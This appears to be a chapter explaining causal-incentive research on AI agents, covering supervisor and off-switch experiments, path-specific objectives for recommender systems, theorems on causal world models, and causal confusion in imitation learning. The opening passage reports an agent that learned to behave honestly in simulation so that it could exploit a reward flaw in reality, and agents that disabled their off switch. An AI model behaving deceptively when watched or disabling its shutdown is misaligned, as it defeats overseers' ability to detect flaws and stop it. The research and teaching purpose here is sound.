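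Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning values exploiting the real task at 3, so it keeps trying to exploit it and the supervisor keeps stopping it. Empirical Sarsa learns that entering reality is usually followed by an abort, so it chooses the simulation. If it does end up in reality, it still compares 3 for exploiting with 2 for honest work, ignoring the supervisor.

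Evolution strategies found a deceptive policy, which behaves honestly in simulation so that it can exploit the flaw in the reward in reality. This policy earns more than the 1.8 that an agent would average by choosing reality and always working honestly. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite earning the least, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

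The supervisor resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem, since both act on what they expect a policy to do. Evolution strategies score whole policies, so their scores include the effect of the supervisor's test, much as a functional agent takes the prediction into account. Q-learning scores single actions, so its scores leave out how the policy affects the test's result.

Two further experiments show that ignoring replacement isn't always safe. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa generally left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. However, individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies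 in the off-switch experiment, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

A designer may be able to get the right behaviour in both cases. If Q-learning is trained on the moves it selected instead of the random moves that took place, it treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This is possible only when the replacement move depends solely on the state and what the policy would do in that state. The test worlds are also very small, so the results are better evidence about the algorithms' objectives than about what a large neural network would learn.

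### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

Developers can also change what the agent is rewarded for without changing the actions available to it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this approach to "delicate state", which means any part of the world that an agent could easily harm by manipulating it and for which developers can't easily write down a good reward. Political opinions are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which opinions its recommender should encourage.

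A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state had the value it would take under a default action. On the graph, this removes the paths from the action to the delicate state. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on that state, because changing it no longer affects the score.

When apolitical posts are the default for the recommender described earlier, they score 0.59 and political posts score 0.53. A recommender trained on these scores would switch from political to apolitical posts, and no one would need to specify which opinions users should have.

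Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, while an agent scored as if the person stayed put takes the long path.

The second agent can still respond to changes it didn't seek. If 10% of its moves are random, it sometimes pushes the person by accident, and then takes the short path because it is clear. Its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43. If each push carried a penalty of 11, which the agent never sees, it would still average 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

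### Choosing the baseline

The recommender's choice depends on the default that its developers pick. With the same click rates as before, the scores are:

| Opinions held as after | Share of users polarised | Apolitical posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 20% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| An even mix of posts | 45% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Political posts | 70% | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Political posts score higher whenever the baseline polarises more than half of users. A company that used its existing recommender as the baseline could therefore end up with the same political posts as before. The new recommender would have no incentive to polarise anyone, but it would choose posts as if users were already polarised.

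Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the baseline for the delicate state from a default policy that developers trust, if they can simulate what would happen under it. Otherwise developers can use a rule for how the state tends to change naturally, or freeze it at its current value if they expect little change. The baseline must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent regains its incentive to influence the state. This advice helps, but it moves part of the ethical problem from writing a reward to deciding which policy is trustworthy.

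### The need for a model of the user

To calculate the 0.53, developers need to know how often users would click on political posts if they had the opinions that apolitical posts produce. Experiments can measure this for a single round of posts, but generally not for several rounds. For example, posts might affect a user's loyalty to the site, which then affects clicks both directly and through opinions. The calculation requires the same user's loyalty to have one value for its direct effect on clicks and another for its effect through opinions, which no experiment can arrange.

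Farquhar and colleagues reply that developers can calculate the objective in a simulation, and perhaps approximate it under further assumptions. Even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. But the scores could still be wrong, and the simulation needs a causal graph and some way to measure users' beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult to obtain.

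A badly built model can also restore the incentive. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fit this model to past clicks, its predictions may already include the effect of polarisation. In the example, the model would predict a click rate of 0.73 for political posts, and the recommender would choose them. The influence diagram is the same however developers build the model. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only when no mechanism except a decision's policy responds to other mechanisms.

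The test for agency can show the difference. Suppose political posts start to polarise only 21% of users instead of 70%. If developers refit the model to the new clicks, its prediction for political posts falls to about 0.53, and a retrained recommender switches to apolitical posts. A recommender scored with opinions held at the apolitical baseline would keep its policy, because its scores would not change.

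### Harm that the agent no longer seeks

Removing an incentive to cause harm doesn't guarantee that the harm stops. Suppose unpolarised users click on political posts with probability 0.60 instead of 0.45. With opinions held at the apolitical baseline, political posts score 0.8 · 0.60 + 0.2 · 0.85 = 0.65, which is more than 0.59. The recommender shows them because people like them, and 70% of users become polarised as a side effect.

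Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked became more likely to return. Several copies of the recommender learned in parallel, and the best periodically replaced the worst. The researchers used the path-specific objective to decide which copies were best. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because building loyalty through good service seemed acceptable.

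Over 100 runs, the new objective reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. All three kinds of baseline gave similar results, with the default policy slightly ahead. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. The more accurately a system predicted what users liked, the more often it showed them the same topics, which strengthened their interest in those topics.

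They answer that the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people encounter influences from many directions and can think critically. They also admit that stability is hard to prove, though an example can prove a system unstable. The simulation can't show whether real users' opinions are stable, because its designers assumed that people become more interested in what they see. A company that relied on this method would still have to measure whether its users' opinions were changing.

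## Theorems on what a capable agent must know about causes

Developers need a causal model of a recommender's users to calculate a path-specific objective for it, and such a model is hard to build. But the recommender may already have learned one. If every agent needs a causal model to cope with many changes in its surroundings, a robust enough AI system contains the information its developers lack, and they could try to extract it.

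Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that decides well after any of a large set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Agents that make better decisions must have learned more accurate models. The result holds however developers built or trained the agent. The need for a causal model isn't obvious, because many AI systems handle new tasks without an explicit one, so shortcuts might have been enough.

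### Shifts and regret

A distributional shift is a difference between the probabilities in an agent's training environment and those in the environment where people use it. In slides about the paper, Richens and Everitt describe a medical assistant that learns to diagnose diseases from records of people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A new patient takes painkillers regularly because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. The prescription is an intervention on painkiller use, so an assistant that treats the painkillers as a sign of illness may give the wrong diagnosis.

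The theorem concerns shifts that result from local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. A mixture of local interventions applies each of them with some probability. The restriction keeps the theorem from presupposing knowledge of the causal graph. A rule that made X depend on Y would create a cycle if Y already depended on X, so defining it requires knowing the graph.

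Regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus the expected utility of the agent's policy. In the ship example, a program that can read the barometer but sails every day has a regret of 3.3, because it earns that much less per day than the captain's rule. The theorem applies to agents whose regret stays below some bound after every mixture of local interventions. It assumes the agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. Adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.

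### Finding causes from the agent's choices

The proof describes how a researcher could reconstruct the causal model by changing the environment and watching what the agent does. Suppose the ship is in a simulator where the researcher can control the weather and air pressure. The agent has no barometer and always makes the best choice. The researcher knows that sailing gains 10 in calm weather and loses 20 in a storm, and that staying in port earns 0, but not how often storms occur.

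To find the probability of a storm, p, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Leave the weather alone and see what the agent does. It sails.
2. Find an intervention that makes the other choice better. If the researcher forces a storm every day, the agent stays in port.
3. Mix the two. Force a storm on a share r of days, chosen at random, tell the agent what r is, and raise r until the agent stops sailing. This happens at r = 0.034.
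4. Solve for p. At the switching point, both choices must have the same expected utility. Sailing breaks even when storms have a probability of 1/3, because 2/3 · 10 = 1/3 · 20. So r + (1 − r) · p = 1/3, which gives p = 0.31.

The researcher has found the probability of a storm without any weather records. To test whether air pressure affects the weather, the researcher repeats the steps with the pressure set to each of its values. When the pressure is low, the agent already stays in port, so the researcher forces calm weather instead of storms.

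| Pressure | Agent's first choice | Weather the researcher forces | Share of days at the switch | Resulting storm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | sail | storm | 3.4% | 0.31 |
| set to low | stay in port | calm | 58.3% | 0.80 |
| set to normal | sail | storm | 25.9% | 0.10 |

Setting the pressure changes the probability of a storm, so pressure is a cause of the weather. If the arrow ran from weather to pressure instead, the last two rows would both give 0.31. The table also lets us calculate the probability a that pressure is low: 0.80 · a + 0.10 · (1 − a) = 0.31, so a is 0.30. These are the figures in the original model of the ship.

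The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, then to the causes of those. It also covers variables that matter only because the agent observes them, such as a barometer. The researcher recovers the entire causal graph upstream of the utility, with its probabilities, by watching only the agent's decision. According to the causal hierarchy, this is enough to answer every question about interventions on those variables.

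Real agents make mistakes, so they may switch too early or too late. If the ship's agent can lose up to 1 a day compared with the best choice (a regret of 1), it might switch at any storm probability between 0.30 and 0.37. From the same switching points, the researcher could conclude only that the probability of a storm is between 0.72 and 0.88 at low pressure and between 0.055 and 0.145 at normal pressure. These ranges don't overlap, so the researcher can still be certain of the arrow from pressure to weather. With a regret of up to 7 they would overlap, and the researcher would have to leave the arrow out. The method can therefore miss a weak causal relation, but it never adds a false one. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret.

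They also tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random between its two options whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. With a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the options, the method still correctly identified which variable was the cause in about 90% of cases, while guessing would be right in half. This suggests the method tolerates considerable error, at least in environments this small.

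The converse is easier to prove. Anyone with the causal model can calculate the best policy after any shift, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. The model recovered from the ship's agent could therefore also be used to calculate the best policy for a fishing boat that earns most in light rain, provided that the weather variable distinguished rain from storms.

### What the theorem assumes

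Richens and Everitt's proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect any variable through which the environment affects utility. Sailing doesn't change the weather, so the ship meets this condition. A recommender that gains clicks by changing its users' opinions doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the environment. If sailing paid more than staying in port in every kind of weather, the agent would always sail, and its choices would reveal nothing.
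- The researcher knows the utility function and which variables make up the environment. These variables must include all common causes, though the agent needn't observe them.
- The agent stays within the regret bound after interventions on every one of these variables, including the hidden ones.
- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of exceptions. For example, a variable might change how much the profits from sailing vary but not their average. An agent that maximises expected utility would ignore it.

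The fourth assumption is the strongest. An agent that copes with changes in the weather but not in air pressure might know nothing about air pressure. Richens and Everitt expect that such an agent still reveals part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and an AI system learns to predict the disease from the symptom. If its training data contain only the joint distribution of the two, they generally don't show which causes which, just as the captain's records couldn't rule out a barometer that controls the air pressure. A policy that performs well under every shift would reveal the causal direction, so no learning method can reliably produce such a policy from these data without further assumptions. Data on symptoms in the new environment could help, because a change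 in how common the disease is would also change how common the symptom is.

### Agents that can reach many goals

The 2024 theorem assumes that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment, which excludes most agents that act on the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their environment. It varies the agent's goal, whereas the 2024 theorem varies the environment.

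| | 2024 theorem | 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must cope with | interventions on the environment | many different goals |
| Effect of its decisions on the environment | none that matters for utility | can change the next state |
| What it observes | possibly only some variables | the full state |
| What a researcher can recover | a causal graph with its probabilities | the probability of each next state after each action |

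A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The environment must have finitely many states, allow the agent to get from any state to any other, and have transition probabilities that don't change over time.

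The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7. A researcher asks the agent either to press a red button and then see the gate open at most k times in 100 pulls, or to press a blue button and then see it open more than k times. A good agent presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. The best agent switches to red at k = 70, so the researcher can estimate the probability at about 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 20% could switch only at 69, 70 or 71, because at any other value the wrong button would lower its chance of success too much.

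For a transition with probability P, the theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2 · P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)))

The gate goal has a depth of 201, because it requires a button press and two sub-goals for each pull. With δ = 0.2, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.05. The same guarantee would hold for an agent that fails 90% of the time if its goals had a depth of 1,601. Agents that pursue long sequences of goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities, even if they usually fail. However, they may not encode rare events. If the gate opened with probability 0.01, the bound would allow an error of 0.011, so the agent's behaviour might not show that the gate opens at all.

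Short-sighted agents need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, no useful bounds on any transition probability can be derived from its policy. If the goal is an open gate at the next step, the agent only has to know that pulling the lever is more likely to work than leaving it alone. It makes the same choice whether the lever works 60% or 90% of the time.

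The 2025 theorem also requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Suppose that each state records both a barometer reading and the weather. An agent could predict tomorrow's reading and weather after each of its actions without knowing whether today's reading affects today's weather. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this point formally. If the agent's actions count as interventions, the recovered probabilities have the form P(next state | state, do(action)). In general, they don't determine the causal relations between variables in the same state, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

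### Theorems with weaker assumptions

Later papers remove some of these restrictions. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the 2024 theorem to agents whose decisions affect their environment, which Richens and Everitt had expected to be possible. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information to calculate the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

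The 2025 proof requires a deterministic agent, which always does the same thing in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 1/2. This limit makes sense because an agent that knew nothing could toss a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent. The estimates from random agents are less accurate but still converge on the true probabilities as the goals get deeper.

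Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to succeed at fewer kinds of goal. Goals that offer a choice between only two sequences are enough, so the agent need not handle goals such as "at most 70 openings in 100 pulls", which combine an enormous number of possible sequences.

Nayebi bounds an agent's average regret over a set of tests instead of requiring it to do well on every goal. Each test is in effect a bet with two sides. Suppose the agent's regret on a bet is at most 10% of the best possible chance of winning. If one side wins 90% of the time, the agent can choose the wrong side at most 11% of the time. If one side wins only 55% of the time, it can choose the wrong side up to 55% of the time, so its choices on close bets are weak evidence of what it knows. Because the bound is on the average, the agent can also be badly wrong about a few transitions if it is right about the rest.

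When the agent sees only part of the state, even good performance may not reveal how the hidden part works, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi therefore proves instead that an agent with low regret must store two histories differently if they lead to clearly different predictions on the tests. For example, an agent that has to predict whether a gate will open can't have the same memory after hearing the bolt slide shut as after hearing it slide back. Other sets of tests require other internal structure. If the environment switches between regimes, the agent must track the current one, which Nayebi compares to a basic function of emotion. The comparison is only about what this tracking does, so it isn't evidence that an agent feels anything.

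These results are called selection theorems because they show which internal structures agents would have if they were selected for good performance. They establish only the structure that the tests require, since an agent does not need to distinguish situations that never call for different choices.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops another assumption, that someone tells the agent which shift has occurred or which goal to pursue. The theorems of 2024 and 2025 give the agent this information as an input, and the researcher recovers the model by varying it. An agent that has to work out its situation from experience must hold the information in its memory.

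### What a recovered model shows about an agent

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model. More exactly, they state that the agent's policy is informationally equivalent to a causal model, so anyone who knew the policy completely could calculate the model. This doesn't show that the agent represents the model internally or consults it when making decisions.

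Suppose a programmer who knows the ship's causal model calculates the best choice for thousands of possible shifts and stores them in a table. A program that only looks up choices in this table would pass the researcher's test, and the researcher could recover a close approximation of the causal model from it. The table contains the information, but the program never reasons about air pressure. With more variables, the table would soon become too large, so a capable agent probably stores the information more compactly, but this argument is about efficiency and isn't part of the theorem. To learn how a system uses the information, researchers have to examine its internal workings or test it directly.

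The proof uses only the policy an agent has after each shift, regardless of how the agent arrived at it. If the agent retrains by trial and error every time the environment changes, a researcher can still recover a causal model, but some of the information may come from the new trials. We can conclude that the agent already had the information only if it adapts without new trials.

Richens and Everitt compare their theorem with the good regulator theorem of 1970. They point out that the older theorem shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a function of the system's state, which can be trivially true. This is weaker than the common summary of the theorem, which is that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt's theorem is much more specific about what the agent's behaviour must contain, but it doesn't describe the agent's inner workings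 either.

The theorems also don't establish whether an agent that exceeds the regret bound has a causal model. It may have none, or it may have a good one and use it badly. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a related result for agents with many goals. If an agent doesn't meet the performance bound in its real environment, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would meet it. A researcher who assumed that the agent was competent could therefore recover the wrong model. To avoid this, the paper certifies a model only for the transitions where the agent is close to optimal.

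### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Developers usually see an AI system act in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much developers can infer about the system's behaviour in the new environment from what they observed in the first. It assumes that the system behaves as if it maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that the system is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where developers observed it.

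In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call tablets and injections. The patient's outcome also depends on blood pressure, which neither treatment affects.

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Good results with tablets | Good results with injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| unhealthy | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Injections work for 60% of all patients and tablets for 40%, so the AI prefers injections. Suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Injections always worked for patients with healthy blood pressure, but they may not remain the better choice, because hidden factors such as fitness may affect both blood pressure and how patients respond. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match the table but make different predictions for the new environment.

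| Model the AI might have learned | Tablets with the second drug | Injections with the second drug | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | injections |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | tablets |

Both models lead to the same behaviour in the original environment, so the AI's developers can't predict its choice in the new one, even though they know exactly what it is trying to achieve.

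As with the switch and the gate, they can still find bounds, because the second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. Under the new conditions, the AI's estimated success rate must be between 40% and 100% for injections and between 20% and 80% for tablets. These ranges overlap, so the AI could choose either.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. They prove that, when the shift sets some variables to fixed values, their test rules out every decision that can be ruled out from the observations. Prediction becomes easier when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. For example, if 80% of patients had healthy blood pressure and the success rates stayed the same, the AI would have to expect injections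 to work for at least 80% of patients and tablets for at most 60%, so its developers could be sure it would choose injections.

These limits are a reason to be careful with safety tests that cover only one kind of environment. An AI system that behaves perfectly in the test could hold any of several causal models, some of which would lead it to act badly elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its decisions fair or harmful. The 2024 theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes a researcher can observe the agent under every relevant intervention. Observing the medical AI with patients who take the second drug would show which treatment it chooses for them, but its choice could become uncertain again with a drug that affected something other than blood pressure.

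## Learned policies that mistake correlation or their own actions for evidence

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, which are records of what an expert observed and did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the expert's action from the observations, and the agent then takes the predicted action. A policy trained this way can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly and still fail when the agent uses it to act.

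A learned policy can make two different errors. In causal confusion, it relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action, such as a brake light. In self-delusion, it treats its own action as evidence about facts that only the expert knew.

### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

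Testing on more recordings wouldn't reveal the mistake. Suppose a recording has 200 moments, the driver brakes for 20 of them in a row as a pedestrian crosses, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong at only two moments, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops braking, so it predicts the driver's actions with 99% accuracy. But when this policy drives the car, the light is off at first, so the policy doesn't brake, which keeps the light off.

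In the recordings, the light and the driver's action are correlated because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. To work when it replaces the expert as driver, a policy needs P(action | do(light)), the probability that the expert would brake if someone else switched the light on or off. The expert would ignore the light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that gets all such probabilities right must have correctly identified the causes of the expert's actions.

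They tested this on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a hopping robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. In the confounded version, they let the policy see its previous action by adding it to the numerical observations or printing it on the game screen. In the original version, they replaced the added numbers with random noise and left the game screen unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

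All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations kept back for testing. With enough demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's score. The confounded ones either needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the expert's actions better than the original policy but scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues also cite results that Wang and colleagues published on two driving policies in a realistic video game. Only one of the policies saw the car's recent path.

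| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information again predicted better but drove worse. This fits causal confusion, but it is weaker evidence than the results from the five tasks, because a car's path contains much more than its previous actions.

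### Finding the real causes

To repair a confused policy, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of the observed variables. They then let it act with different subsets and score each variable by the rewards that follow. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

In MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. Another method, which matches the expert's whole behaviour, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. In the Atari games, a second network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs improved performance in all three games, but asking the expert didn't help.

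The demonstrations alone would not have been enough to identify the causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's current action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 for the two real causes. Given the previous step, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, so a standard discovery algorithm would have rejected all three as causes. Such algorithms assume faithfulness, which fails here because the previous step completely determines the current state.

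Later researchers looked for less demanding fixes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on policies that copy the previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of the problem. Because the previous action is known in advance to be the source of the error, the policy can be trained without any trial runs. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary only the state in which a demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences the expert. They apply it to two simple control systems.

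The problem remained open in 2025 and 2026. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a robot's performance fell drastically after a mild change to its surroundings, because it had learned to base its decisions on the surroundings as well as the target. *GABRIL* (2025) discourages policies from relying on irrelevant parts of an image by using records of where people look. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point as the brake light example, that cloning estimates what the expert does when a state occurs rather than what the expert would do if someone set the state.

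A cloned policy can fail for reasons other than causal confusion. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also lists gaps in the data, the amount of history the policy sees and choices made in training. The distinctive sign of causal confusion is that giving the policy more information makes it act worse.

### When the expert sees something the learner doesn't

A learner can also fail because it has too little information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film traffic from above. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions (Z) and a driver's acceleration (X), but not the tail light of the car in front (L), which the driver also watches.

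In their numerical version, Z and L are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right action is to accelerate when they match and not when they differ. The driver always gets this right and earns a reward of 1. But the footage shows the driver accelerating half the time whatever Z is, so a policy that reproduces the footage exactly chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance imitable if the learner can use the records and the causal graph to find a policy that is sure to match it. They prove that performance is imitable exactly when some set of variables the learner can use blocks every back-door path between the action and the reward. The learner can then match the expert by taking each action as often as the expert did for the same values of those variables.

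Behavioural cloning is therefore justified if the learner sees everything the expert's decision depends on. It fails in the driving example because nothing in the footage blocks the path X ← L → reward. If the tail light affected the driver's decision but not the reward, copying the driver's response to Z would be enough.

An effect can be identifiable even when the expert is not imitable. Suppose only the expert sees a coin toss, and earns a reward of 1 by making X match it. X affects the reward through a third variable, as smoking affects cancer through tar. The front-door formula then gives the average reward of any policy that can't see the coin, but that average is always 0.5, so no such policy earns as much as the expert.

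If the records leave out the reward, nobody can calculate how an action affects it. But a learner who takes each action as often as the expert did will still earn the same average reward, as long as no hidden cause affects both the action and the reward.

The criterion uses only the graph, and Zhang and colleagues show that the probabilities in the records can sometimes make imitation possible when the criterion isn't met. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to tasks with several decisions in a row.

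### The prize and the frog

Self-delusion can occur without a misleading brake light, even when the learned probabilities are correct. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with a game in which a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location, θ, always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened (a) and what was inside (o), but the records don't include θ.

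```
θ → a → o
θ → o
```

The model predicts the expert perfectly well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens one, it predicts a prize with probability 1.

Now suppose that the model plays the game itself. It picks a box at random, because it predicts that the expert is equally likely to pick any box. If it then conditions on its own pick, it predicts a prize with probability 1, whichever box it picked, because the expert would only have opened the box with the prize. The correct probability is 1/2, because a random pick contains no information about where the prize is.

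The model gets the right answer if it treats its pick as an intervention. Surgery removes the arrow from θ to a, so the pick leaves the probability of each location at 1/2, and the back-door formula gives

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

The next table compares the two ways of updating. "Rescaled" means divided by the sum over all values of θ, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

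| | Own pick as an observation | Own pick as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of θ after picking a and finding o | P(θ) · P(a \| θ) · P(o \| θ, a), rescaled | P(θ) · P(o \| θ, a), rescaled |
| Prize is in box 1, after picking box 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Prize is in box 2, after finding a frog in box 1 | undefined (0/0) | 1 |

The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were at θ. This factor is evidence about θ when the expert chose the action, but not when the model did. The model should therefore learn from the effects of its actions, not from the fact that it took them.

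In the last row, an agent that treats its pick as an intervention learns from the frog that the prize is in the other box. The deluded agent has already ruled out that box, so no location is consistent with all its beliefs.

Conditioning on its own pick does no harm if the agent can see θ, since the pick adds no information about θ. It does little harm if other observations soon reveal θ. Whether the agent should condition on its pick or treat it as an intervention also depends on the causal graph. If someone hid the prize after hearing the agent's pick and always put it in that box, the pick would determine where the prize is.

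### Learning from a sequence of actions

The delusion can persist when experts sometimes make mistakes. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose an agent with a model of this expert pulls arm 3 first. The formulas above give these probabilities that arm 3 is the best.

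| | Own pull as an observation | Own pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a payout | 82% | 43% |
| After no payout | 33% | 8% |

The deluded agent becomes more confident in arm 3 even when it gets no reward, because it treats its own pull as evidence for the arm, and that evidence outweighs the missing reward. It is then more likely to pull the arm again, which adds more false evidence.

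Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the agent conditioned on its pulls, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, pulling that arm 19 times in one of them. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first and chose the best arm on 14 of the 15 pulls at the ends of its runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the difference.

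The corrected agent uses an existing method called Thompson sampling. At each step, it samples a value of θ according to its current probabilities and does what the expert would do if that value were true. It explores while it is uncertain and keeps choosing the same arm once the results favour it. Ortega and colleagues derive this method from imitation with interventions and state that it converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

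### Asking for a good result

Some systems choose actions by conditioning on a goal. They learn from records that include the final result, then select the action that usually came before the desired result. This can also produce a delusion, because choosing a goal is itself an action by the agent and doesn't change the hidden facts.

In the captain's logbook, every day with a gain of 10 was a calm day on which he sailed. A program that can't see the weather or the barometer, and copies what the captain did on days with a gain of 10, will always sail. In effect, it assumes calm weather because it is set to aim for a profit. If a storm cost 30 instead of 20, the program would still sail every day and lose 2.4 on average.

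### Teaching a model to disregard its own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose training an agent with memory on many tasks, using two kinds of error signal:

- For observations, the agent predicts what will happen next, and the training penalises it according to what actually happens. This is factual teaching.
- For actions, the agent chooses and carries out its own action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The training penalises the agent for giving the expert's action a low probability, whatever the agent itself did. This is counterfactual teaching.

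During this training, the agent's memory contains actions it chose without knowing θ. Treating them as clues to θ would worsen its predictions, so the agent learns to disregard them. The training resembles an older method called DAgger, in which an expert corrects a learner in situations the learner has reached by itself. DAgger deals with unfamiliar situations, which matter less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but the bias from a hidden θ remains however much data the learner has.

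The drawback is that an expert who knows θ must be available throughout training. If developers have only recordings, the agent may open box 1 where the expert opened box 2, and the recording can't show what would have happened after the agent's choice. Using a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was probably in a different box in that recording. Ortega and colleagues leave this case open and conclude that solving it requires assumptions about the hidden causes.

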